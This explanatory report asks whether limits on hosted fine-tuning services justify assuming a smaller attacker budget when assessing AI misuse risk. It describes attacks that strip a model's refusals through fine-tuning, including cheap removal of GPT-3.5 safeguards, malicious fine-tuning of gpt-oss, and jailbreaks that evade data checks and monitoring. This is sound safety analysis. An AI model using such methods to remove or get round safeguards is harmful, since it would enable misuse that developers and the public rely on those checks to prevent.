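# Do restrictions on hosted fine-tuning justify assuming a smaller attacker budget?

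## What an attacker budget is and how hosted fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples or rewards, which changes how the model behaves. Companies mostly use it for routine tasks, such as getting a chatbot to sort support tickets or keep to a fixed format. It can also remove a model's refusals or make the model better at something dangerous, so a developer assessing what harm a model could do after release has to consider retrained versions too. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, therefore advised evaluators to measure what a model can do after a plausible amount of further enhancement, not just what it can already do.

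What counts as plausible depends on who does the retraining, so assessors assume an attacker budget: the money, computing power, data, skill, time and number of attempts the attacker can use. Customers can fine-tune some models only through a paid service on the provider's servers, with rules and checks. A smaller budget looks reasonable for these models, but how much smaller, if at all, depends on how those rules and checks affect an attack.

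### What safety training does and what fine-tuning changes

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. The developer then trains it to be useful and to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models that anyone can download, describes this stage as teaching the models to refuse a wide range of content and to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around the refusals. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers (about 117 billion in the larger gpt-oss model) that determine its output. The weights also store the model's knowledge, and they usually still contain the information that the model declines to give. Developers can separately try to keep knowledge out of the model, as OpenAI did by filtering hazardous biology from the training text.

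Several findings surveyed in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that refusals are fairly superficial. Safety training appears to constrain mainly the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer. Suppressing a single direction in a model's internal activity disabled refusal completely. This would help explain why fine-tuning on a little harmful data can undo refusals, and why innocent data sometimes does so by accident.

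Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights and has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies example requests paired with the desired answers, and training makes similar answers more likely. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies requests and a grader that scores the model's answers. The service samples several answers to each request and adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns that this cannot help a model with a 0% success rate at the task, because it produces no successful answers to reinforce.

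### One job on a hosted service

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and retrain it. Whoever does so chooses the data, training method, settings and number of steps, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot add safeguards or revoke access after such a release. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads data, the provider trains the model, and the customer sends requests to the trained model without ever holding its weights.

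A customer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, includes the log of one such job, which shows the order of events. Before the log begins, the customer has opened an account and uploaded a file of examples. At 15:31:07 the customer creates the job, which means naming a base model, a training file and a training method. The first restrictions act here: the provider decides who may hold an account and what is on the menu. (OpenAI is now winding its service down and has closed it to new users, though existing customers can still create jobs for a time.)

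The provider then checks the training data. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service starts automatically screening the training file when the job starts, not when the customer uploads it. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI models through its own cloud, and its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for models of the GPT-4 generation, describes a similar screen for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. If the harmful content exceeds a set severity, the job fails before training begins.

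In the log, training starts at 15:31:17 and finishes at 16:18:34. During those 47 minutes the provider controls the procedure and could add protections. Li and colleagues describe one such method, BackdoorAlign, in which the provider adds safety examples to the customer's data behind a secret prefix of 150 random tokens, then puts the same prefix in front of every later request. Eleven examples were enough to restore refusals to nearly their original level. The method doesn't work when the user controls the model's inputs, because the user can leave out the prefix.

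The customer still cannot use the finished model. At 16:18:34 the service starts testing it against OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI lists 13 categories of harm, each with a pass threshold, and blocks a model that fails too many examples in any of them. Microsoft runs simulated conversations with the tuned model and applies thresholds that customers cannot change. In the logged job the test hit an internal error and the job failed after three attempts, so the customer got no model even though the training had succeeded.

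A tuned model that passes the provider's checks runs only on the provider's servers, so every request and answer goes through the provider. Microsoft analyses requests and answers for harmful content and for patterns that suggest abuse. A provider that finds abuse can close the account, which also ends the user's access to the tuned model.

### The budget is a list

Assessments that spell out their assumptions define an attacker budget by skills and resources as well as money. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of gpt-oss done for OpenAI before the model's release, assumes an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time. It also assumes that the attacker could not build a comparable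 model from scratch.

Money alone would not justify that last assumption. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, which is also seven figures. The imagined attacker can't build the model mostly because they lack the expertise, and a single sum would not show this. Data is also a separate item. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise treats malicious users as varying separately in technical ability, knowledge of the field and access to computing power.

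The list matters even more for hosted fine-tuning, because the service limits some items and supplies others. It restricts data and methods, but it provides the hardware and the training software, and OpenAI tells customers that they need not manage reinforcement learning infrastructure themselves. An attacker who can pay for the service but has little engineering skill may be better off using it than working with downloaded weights.

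### Budget, price and cap

The attack price is the least an attacker must spend for an attack that works against a given model and its defences. An attack is feasible when the attacker's budget covers the price on every item of the list. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) builds a safety argument around a quantity of this kind. The developer has testers attack the safeguards, estimates the effort needed to evade them, and feeds the estimate into a model of how far that effort would deter misuse.

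*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) formally defines an attacker's budget as a number of training steps. In slightly simplified notation, let f(t) be the model's measured harmfulness after t steps of harmful training, and let φ be the most harmfulness the defender will accept. A defence has strong resistance if f(t) ≤ φ for every t. It has weak resistance if harmfulness crosses φ, but only after more steps than the attacker's budget allows. Let t\* be the number of steps needed to cross φ. An attacker with a budget of T steps succeeds when t\* ≤ T.

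A restriction can stop an attack by raising t\*, which makes the attack more expensive, or by setting a ceiling C on the training anyone can buy. Under a ceiling, an attacker who could afford T steps gets only the smaller of T and C, so money beyond the cost of C steps doesn't help.

Defences built into an open-weight model can only make harmful training harder, not prevent it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, put six such defences into four open-weight models, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes through the data. All 72 runs ended with a model more harmful than it was at release, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one model and some attacks damaged the model's general ability. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a newer defence that also slows harmful training without preventing it.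 Zloczower and colleagues quote a rule of thumb from earlier work on attacking machine-learning systems, that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. A hosted provider could create such an attacker by refusing to sell more than 100 iterations.

It is unclear whether providers limit a customer's total training. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service accepts at most 50,000 training examples per file, which limits a single job. Its supervised service, however, accepts an already tuned model as the starting point for a new job. Where customers can chain jobs this way, a per-job limit does not cap total training.

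The table sorts the restrictions by their likely main effect. Some are what the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* calls access safeguards, which keep attackers out of the system. Others are system safeguards, which stop attackers who already have access from getting harmful behaviour.

| Stage | Restriction | Likely main effect on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Identity checks, closed customer lists | Dearer attempts; a cap if the attacker cannot get another account |
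| Job creation | Fixed menu of models, methods and settings | Cap on the kind and amount of training |
| Data check | Rejection of harmful files | Dearer: the attacker must disguise the data |
| Training | Protections the provider adds | Dearer |
| Test of the tuned model | Blocking of models that fail | Dearer: the attacker must try again |
| Use | Monitoring and account closure | Cap on how long the attacker can use the model |

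Restrictions on hosted fine-tuning can make an attack harder without raising its dollar cost. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails its data check, or for the training run if the model fails the later test, so an attacker who is caught loses time and perhaps an account, but no money.

The distinction also prevents double counting. Only a cap justifies assuming a smaller budget. If a data check instead makes an attack ten times more expensive, the attacker still has as much money as before, so the assessor should compare the original budget with the new price. Cutting the budget to a tenth as well would count the check twice.

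### Removing refusals and adding skill

An attacker can use fine-tuning for refusal removal or for capability training. Refusal removal makes a model answer harmful requests that it was trained to decline. As a harmless analogy, suppose a bookseller has trained a model never to reveal how a novel ends. The model knows the endings, so a few dozen examples of questions answered with the ending would probably be enough to make it reveal them. Capability training makes a model better at a task. If the bookseller's model translates badly into Faroese, a few dozen examples won't fix that. The training would require a lot of good Faroese text or a reliable way to score the model's attempts.

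Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss both to stop refusing and to become more skilled in biology. To remove refusals, they ran a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, with little loss of ability on a general science benchmark. Testers use this kind of model, called helpful-only, to see what a model can do without its safeguards. To add skill in biology, they needed much more: collections of specialist questions, a synthetic dataset of laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, and training with a web browser. The model improved substantially on many biology tests but still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols.

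Test scores can blur the difference between teaching a model new skills and removing its refusals. On one set of long biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the biology training, which also removed refusals, it beat the expert baseline. Some of that rise came from new skill, and some came from knowledge that the refusals had hidden.

Hosted restrictions are likely to affect refusal removal and capability training differently. A limit on the number of examples barely hinders refusal removal, which needs very few, but it could greatly hinder capability training. A data check may do the opposite, because the obvious examples for removing refusals are plainly harmful, while training data for a dangerous skill can look like ordinary science. Wallace and colleagues point out that dangerous skills could even arise as a by-product of fine-tuning for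 benign ones.

### The argument in premises

The case for assuming a smaller budget goes like this:

1. An attacker can train the model only through the provider's service.
2. The service blocks or limits harmful training.
3. So the assessment may assume less fine-tuning than it would for an open-weight model.

The evidence about access that bears on premise 1 includes how well the provider guards the weights and whether any other company offers fine-tuning of the model. Guarding the weights matters because a thief would have the same freedom as someone who downloaded an open model. If nobody offers fine-tuning, the premise holds trivially and the assessor only has to consider theft.

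Premise 2 depends on the limits on methods and settings, the detection rate of the data check (the share of malicious jobs it catches), the test of the tuned model, and above all the results of researchers' attacks on real services. In a 2023 experiment, researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples and less than 20 cents. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, drew on this experiment to argue that fine-tuning services bring the risk of closed models closer to that of open ones. The result is strong evidence against premise 2 for refusal removal on the services of that time, but it does not show that anyone could have taught the model a dangerous skill as cheaply.

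Even if both premises are true, they don't establish how much smaller the budget should be, because "blocks or limits" could mean anything from a minor obstacle to a complete block. Suppose a data check catches 90% of malicious jobs. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the provider closes the account after the first failure and the attacker cannot open another, the chance stays at 10%. Evidence about identity checks and account closures is therefore relevant to the step from the premises to the conclusion, because it determines how many attempts the budget should include.

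## The budgets that current risk assessments assume

In its 2025 study of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Tests of closed models often use a helpful-only version instead, which amounts to assuming an attacker who gets past every refusal but trains the model no further. Hosted fine-tuning falls somewhere between the two, so it can be a reason to lower the budget if the assessor starts from the first assumption, or to raise it if they start from the second.

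### The seven-figure attacker

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss once its weights were public. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is little evidence of how a version retrained by an attacker would behave. The team therefore retrained the larger gpt-oss model as an attacker might, using the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and called this malicious fine-tuning.

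Wallace and colleagues imagine a skilled, well-equipped attacker with a seven-figure budget for computing time. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, that buys between 500,000 and nearly five million hours. They offer the sum only as an example, and their main text doesn't include the cost of their own training runs. Nobody has shown that an attack needs a seven-figure budget.

The team had resources that an outside attacker with $5 million would lack: OpenAI's most effective in-house training techniques, the browsing data behind Deep Research, and a dataset on practical laboratory know-how that OpenAI had built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. But a determined attacker could have done more in other ways. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as fairly small and patchy (for example, it included no real, previously unknown software flaws) and their tools as basic. They accept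 that they may not have reached the model's full capability.

### What the money bought in biology

The team reported results for a version of gpt-oss with its refusals removed and for one that also had capability training, so readers can ask how much each kind of training contributed.

Early experiments had shown that the model trailed human experts most at debugging laboratory protocols, so the biology training included protocols with deliberate errors inserted by OpenAI's o3 model. The closed o3 model also served as the baseline for comparison, because OpenAI had judged it to be below the "High" risk level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks.

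The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientific papers tend to leave out, but lower than o3 on the other in-house biology tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It generally scored higher than the best open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, though often only slightly. Its clearest lead over them was on troubleshooting 52 laboratory protocols that PhD scientists had written up from their own work, but the original gpt-oss also scored higher than them on that test. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from them.

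Wallace and colleagues' breakdown of the biology gains is more useful for assessing hosted fine-tuning. They attribute most of the gains to refusal removal and the web browser, leaving a smaller share for the specialist biology data. The browser is hard to classify because the team trained the model to use it, but an attacker can also connect a model to a search tool without fine-tuning.

Some other ways of spending more helped little. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not raise scores. The team also infers that an attacker may get no quick gains from further training on biology texts. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's initial training, but after refusal removal the model did about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut in this way. However, the team says that restoring the hazardous documents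 OpenAI had filtered out could help.

### What it bought in cybersecurity

The training achieved even less in cybersecurity. The team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. In these challenges, the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. Scores on the professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The team also tested the models in five simulated networks, where an attack takes a chain of steps, and every model scored zero unless it got hints.

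Wallace and colleagues give several reasons. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its performance on them. The browser also helped little, because the trained model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something that advanced the task in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work through long tasks, so a little more training on cybersecurity had limited room to improve it.

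The team also briefly tried supervised fine-tuning, training gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from an internal precursor of o3. Scores did not improve, even when gpt-oss first reworded the solutions to be closer to its own style. If this holds generally, a service that sells only supervised fine-tuning would give an attacker little extra cybersecurity skill. But the evidence is one short experiment on one model that had already had a lot of reinforcement learning. The result also doesn't apply to removing refusals, for which supervised fine-tuning works well.

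Repeated attempts were more promising for an attacker. The team extrapolated from the scores and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many tries when privately searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. So the number of attempts in a budget depends on the target as well as the provider.

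These scores are from 2025. By August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI models were at the top risk level of the company's framework. A model with fewer general weaknesses might gain more from specialist training than gpt-oss did, because clumsy tool use would no longer hold it back, or it might have even less left to learn. An assessor can reuse the attacker description for a newer model but would have to measure the gains from training again.

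### METR's review and whose budget counts

METR reviewed the method before OpenAI released gpt-oss. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and needed OpenAI's approval for the published account. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One of the six was to state what the study assumed about the computing power, machine-learning expertise and data access of attackers with few resources.

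METR accepted the published paper's list of assumptions as an answer. But METR had asked about attackers with few resources, and the list describes one with many. The study therefore gives no starting figure for an attacker with, say, $5,000 and no engineering experience. This is a serious gap for hosted fine-tuning, because such an attacker has the most to gain from the service.

Another urgent recommendation was to report refusal rates before and after training and to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI responded with results for the version with only its refusals removed. Without those results, an assessor could not tell how much of the danger a limit on capability training might prevent.

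METR also pointed out a case that the review did not cover. A biology start-up might do major retraining for its own legitimate purposes and then release the weights, which others could use or train further. The start-up could have far more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker.

This case matters because a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Few novices could run a large reinforcement learning project, but they can download an open-weight model that someone else has fine-tuned, and "uncensored" versions of many such models are already public. So for an open-weight model, the relevant budget is the largest that anyone willing to share the result might spend.

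Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can't publish the tuned weights because they never hold them. A novice would therefore have to do the training themselves or get access through a customer's account or product, which the provider can shut off. This is a reason to assume a smaller attacker budget even if the service's data check is poor. The reason is weaker if a comparable open-weight model exists, since the novice could use a retrained version of that model instead.

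METR was less satisfied with OpenAI's response to its request for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them. How precisely an assessor needs to estimate the budget depends on how far the model is from the threshold. If a model scores far below it after a million dollars of training, the assessor can be wrong about the budget by a factor of two without changing the verdict, but the same mistake could reverse the verdict for a model near the threshold.

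### What developers assume for closed models

Wallace and colleagues applied different standards to gpt-oss and o3. They gave gpt-oss both helpful-only training and capability training, but for biology they tested o3 only as a helpful-only model. They called this an upper-bound proxy for what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3 or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. (For cybersecurity they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.) Leaving out capability training is reasonable if nobody outside the company can retrain the model, but harder to defend if customers can.

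Developers' general policies allow both approaches. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve companies as of December 2025. Seven included a commitment on elicitation, which is testers' effort to get a model's best performance so that they don't underestimate its abilities. Several referred to scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools or work in several steps.

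| Developer | What the testers do | What determines how far they go |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | Test without safety training; at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals | Resources of a realistic attacker |
| OpenAI (version 2) | Use a version with negligible refusals, the highest settings and the best available scaffolding | The assumed adversary and the expected level of access |
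| Google DeepMind (version 3.0, since replaced) | Add suitable scaffolding and "other augmentations" | The systems people are likely to build with the model |
| Meta | Add tools and scaffolding that a particular attacker might use | Planned form of release; may include the attacker's money and access to computing power |
| G42 | Use prompting, fine-tuning and tools to overcome refusals and improve performance | Not stated |
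| Microsoft | Fine-tune on the capability under test, or improve prompts and scaffolding | Resources of the assumed attackers |
| Amazon | Run "maximal capability evaluations" | Not stated |

The wording of OpenAI's framework most clearly lets a provider match the assumed attacker to the expected conditions of use. Under the framework, testers tailor their methods to the level of access they expect, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI will release the weights. A provider could infer that it need not fine-tune a model in testing if the weights stay private. But if the provider sells fine-tuning, training by customers is part of the expected access, and the same wording would be a reason to include fine-tuning in the tests.

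In another clause, OpenAI lists "enabling finetuning" next to releasing weights as a change in deployment that can make an earlier assessment out of date. This supports the broader reading, since it implies that opening a fine-tuning service can change the risk. OpenAI doesn't specify how much training its testers should then do.

Microsoft matches the testers' effort to the resources of attackers in its threat model, as Anthropic did in version 2.2. Meta's wording covers both how a model is released and what resources an attacker has. In its own commentary, METR favours more testing. It considers tests with fine-tuning especially relevant when users can fine-tune the model or the developer may later improve its own fine-tuning, and it also recommends them as preparation for the theft of a model's weights.

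Some of these policies have changed since METR's comparison. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The main sections of the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), commit the company to significant effort in investigating the case for risk, but have no equivalent of the old clause on elicitation. That doesn't show that Anthropic tests less thoroughly. It also describes its evaluations in a separate plan to comply with California's AI safety law, which Bloomberg Government covered in *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

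Version 3.4 does describe the resources of one kind of attacker. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers a "well-resourced team", such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. That sum is in the same range as the one in the gpt-oss study, but it has to pay for an entire weapons programme, including designing and spreading the agent. An assessor who treated all of it as the fine-tuning budget would overstate that budget.

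Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework to version 3.1 in April 2026. The update restructured the section on risk management, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter. OpenAI has kept its Preparedness Framework and added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal compliance. In both, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real misuse. eWeek reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, so the clause on expected access may change.

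None of these clauses specifies a fine-tuning budget for hosted models, whether in money, training steps or data.

### What European and American guidance adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. In Appendix 3.2, which METR quotes in part, signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model. The appendix lists fine-tuning as an example technique, and the list makes no exception for models that stay on the provider's servers.

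According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the appendix also requires elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use context. On that summary, a provider may take its own service into account but may not assume that an attacker is only as capable as a typical customer. Suppose a provider sells supervised fine-tuning with at most 1,000 examples per customer. A test that met both requirements would have skilled people do the most damaging training that 1,000 examples allow. A test with no fine-tuning would miss what customers can do, and a million-dollar reinforcement learning run would go beyond what the service permits.

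The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) is a draft for public comment that contains voluntary recommendations. It advises evaluators to get the best performance they can from a model, including by fine-tuning it. If an attacker could apply more effort or resources than the evaluators did, they should allow for the gap when they interpret the results. The draft gives no formula for this, but it suggests leaving a margin of safety between the developer's estimate of the risk and the risk that the deployment may actually pose, with a larger margin where the risk is more severe or less certain.

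Its advice on red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would, is easier to apply to hosted fine-tuning. Testers should consider each level of access, from a limited connection to the provider's servers up to the weights themselves, and find the lowest level at which they reach their goal. For a hosted model, they could try prompts alone, then the fine-tuning service as customers see it, then unrestricted training. Restrictions on fine-tuning offer no protection against an attack that works with prompts alone, but they do protect against one that needs unrestricted training, at least when the attackers have no more skill or time than the testers. If the testers have less expertise or time than a real attacker, the institute suggests making up for it, for example by giving them extra access or breaking the task into smaller parts.

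The draft also advises developers to consider when to offer hosted fine-tuning at all, because users could train a model on data about dangerous tasks (capability training) or make it refuse less often (refusal removal). It doesn't set an attacker budget for either.

### Counting refusal removal only once

A developer worried about misuse has to estimate how much the model could help an attacker if the safeguards failed, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. Developers use helpful-only tests for the first estimate. These tests assume the attacker already has a model without refusals, obtained free of charge and with no risk of detection. A check that rejects harmful training files doesn't affect the result, because nobody in the test had to get a file past it.

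Suppose a model refuses all 100 dangerous tasks in a test. Its helpful-only version completes 60 of them, and 70 after all the capability training that an attacker with open weights could afford. If the model is available only through a hosted service, restrictions on training can justify an estimate between 60 and 70. If they rule out capability training altogether, the estimate is 60 but no lower, because the helpful-only version completes those 60 tasks without any capability training.

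The same point can be put in symbols. Let H be the helpful-only score and T(b) the best score an attacker can reach with a capability-training budget of b, so that T(0) = H. If the service allows less training than open weights would, then

H ≤ T(b_hosted) ≤ T(b_open).

The most that restrictions can take off the capability estimate is T(b_open) − H, which is 10 tasks in the example.

The double-counting error comes from using one restriction to lower both the capability estimate and the safeguard estimate. Suppose the service's data check stops 90% of attempts at refusal removal, and the attacker has one attempt and no other way past the refusals. The attacker then has a 10% chance of getting help with 60 tasks, an average of 6. Now suppose the assessor has already cut the capability estimate from 60 to 6 because refusal removal usually fails. Applying the 10% chance again in the safeguard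 assessment gives 0.6, which makes the model look ten times safer than it is. Cutting the attacker's budget because an attack has become more expensive is a different mistake, but an assessor could easily make both.

If the developer tested a closed model without capability training, the estimate is already H and there is nothing to subtract. The estimate should go up if the provider then opens a fine-tuning service that allows some capability training. Restrictions on hosted fine-tuning justify a smaller budget only relative to the budget for an open-weight model.

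The gpt-oss results suggest that the assumed attacker budget can make little difference to a risk assessment. In cybersecurity, the gain from capability training was within the margin of error. In biology, refusal removal and browsing accounted for most of the improvement. An assessor who had assumed no capability training for gpt-oss would probably have reached a similar overall verdict. This may not be true for a model that has had less training, or for a field in which the attacker has unusually good data.

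A helpful-only test may overestimate what an attacker can achieve by fine-tuning a hosted model. OpenAI's team got refusals down to nearly zero and adjusted the training so that the model kept its scientific ability, while an attacker who slips a few dozen examples past a data check may end up with a model that still refuses sometimes or has become less able. That difference could justify assuming a weaker attacker if fine-tuning were the only way around refusals. But attackers can also jailbreak the model or split a request into innocent-looking parts, and both methods, when they succeed, use the original, undamaged model. The helpful-only test stands in for those methods too, so even a perfect block on harmful fine-tuning would not be a reason to drop it.

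The price of removing refusals belongs in the assessment of the safeguards, where the developer argues that refusals, filters and monitoring will keep attackers from using the model's capabilities. A cheap fine-tuning job that removes the refusals undermines part of that argument. How much this matters depends on the helpful-only score. OpenAI could release gpt-oss knowing that anyone could remove its refusals, because even after capability training the model did not exceed o3 overall, and o3 was below the "High" level. If a hosted model is dangerous in its helpful-only form, the developer is relying on the safeguards alone, and the case for offering fine-tuning depends heavily on how much an attacker must pay to remove them through the service.

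## Which models, training methods and settings customers can use

If a developer keeps a model off every fine-tuning service, customers cannot give it any capability training, and the estimate of what an attacker could do with it drops to the helpful-only score. For a model that customers can train, the drop depends on which methods the service sells and how much training a customer can buy. Most models available for fine-tuning in December 2026 are old. OpenAI's own service trains only models from April 2025 and will stop taking jobs in January, but Microsoft sells reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-5 to approved customers.

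### What each service sells

Customers can usually set the number of epochs (passes through the training data), the batch size (how many examples the service processes before each update of the weights) and the learning rate (which scales the size of each update). OpenAI and Microsoft sell supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, and also preference training, in which the customer supplies a better and a worse answer to each request.

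| Service | Newest tunable model | Methods | Settings and limits | Price of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November 2026) | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, 19 months older than GPT-6.2 Astra | Supervised, preference | Customer sets passes, learning rate and batch size; at least 10 examples; existing customers only | $25 per million tokens (GPT-4.1), $5 (mini) |
| Microsoft (May 2026) | GPT-5, 15 months older than GPT-6.2 Astra | Reinforcement for GPT-5 and o4-mini; supervised and preference for the GPT-4.1 family | Same three settings for supervised jobs; batches of up to 256; at least 10 examples; files under 512 MB | Varies by training tier; hourly charge for keeping a tuned model running |
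| Google, through Vertex AI (May 2026) | A Gemini model, version unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Amazon, through Bedrock (May 2026) | A Claude model, version unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The prices in OpenAI's row come from the company's price list, *Flagship models*, which offers training only on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The list appears to be current, because its first entry is GPT-6.2 Astra, which Microsoft began selling on 17 November (Microsoft, 2026). Other parts of OpenAI's documentation are out of date. *Create fine-tuning job*, a technical reference for programmers, still lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as a model to train, and the guide to reinforcement fine-tuning still lists o4-mini, although OpenAI had scheduled both for shutdown on 23 October. For an outside assessor, the price list is a better guide to what customers can do, and trying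 to create a job is better still.

Most of the details about Microsoft come from its own *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, which lists GPT-5 as a private preview. At the end of May, Microsoft announced that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 had reached "gated" general availability, meaning it is a finished product that customers need approval to use.

There is much less evidence on Google and Amazon. In May 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reported that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but it didn't name the versions. An assessor of a Gemini or Claude model would have to ask the provider whether customers can fine-tune that model before assuming a smaller attacker budget.

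### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it stopped accepting jobs from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers. An attacker who had no OpenAI account in May has therefore been unable to fine-tune a model there since, except through someone else's account.

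Tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they were trained from. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will be able to use the result for about a week. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, so a few tuned models could last longer.

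Reinforcement fine-tuning ended earlier. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model customers could train this way, and for its tuned versions. By late November the price list no longer included reinforcement fine-tuning.

OpenAI has not presented any of this as a safety measure. In an email to developers quoted by Sawers, the company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting has become cheaper and faster than training, and that fewer customers need fine-tuning. It gave reliability and a simpler choice for developers as its reasons for retiring o4-mini and other older models in October. One customer in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that the company wanted to save money.

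The motive affects how long an assessor can rely on the restriction, but not what an attacker can do today. A company that stopped selling fine-tuning because few people wanted it could start again when demand returns, without thinking of this as weakening a safeguard. An assessor who relies on the closure should therefore say so, and, in line with OpenAI's own framework, the assessment should lapse if the service reopens.

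The published dates also apply only to "self-serve" fine-tuning, which customers start without talking to anyone at OpenAI. They don't rule out training arranged by private contract.

### Microsoft is adding options

OpenAI's models will remain tunable after January because Microsoft sells training on them too. In February 2026, davevoutila (2026) wrote for Microsoft in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that existing customers could keep training those two models, and advertised Microsoft's platform as the only place to do it. In April, Microsoft (2026) opened o4-mini training in more than a dozen regions at lower rates. It added GPT-5 training in May.

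An assessor who checked only OpenAI's own service in February 2027 would therefore conclude that nobody can fine-tune GPT-5, although approved Microsoft customers may well be able to. An assessment that assumes an attacker can train the model only through the provider's service has to cover every company the developer has licensed to sell training.

On 24 November Microsoft also released Programmed Training in public preview. Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, says it lets customers write the training loop while Microsoft runs the chips. The training loop is the program that controls which examples to use, how to score the answers and how to update the weights. If the product covers closed models such as GPT-5, it could remove most of the limits on method and settings discussed below. If it covers only open-weight models, it makes little difference to an assessment, because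 anyone who rents chips can already write their own loop for those.

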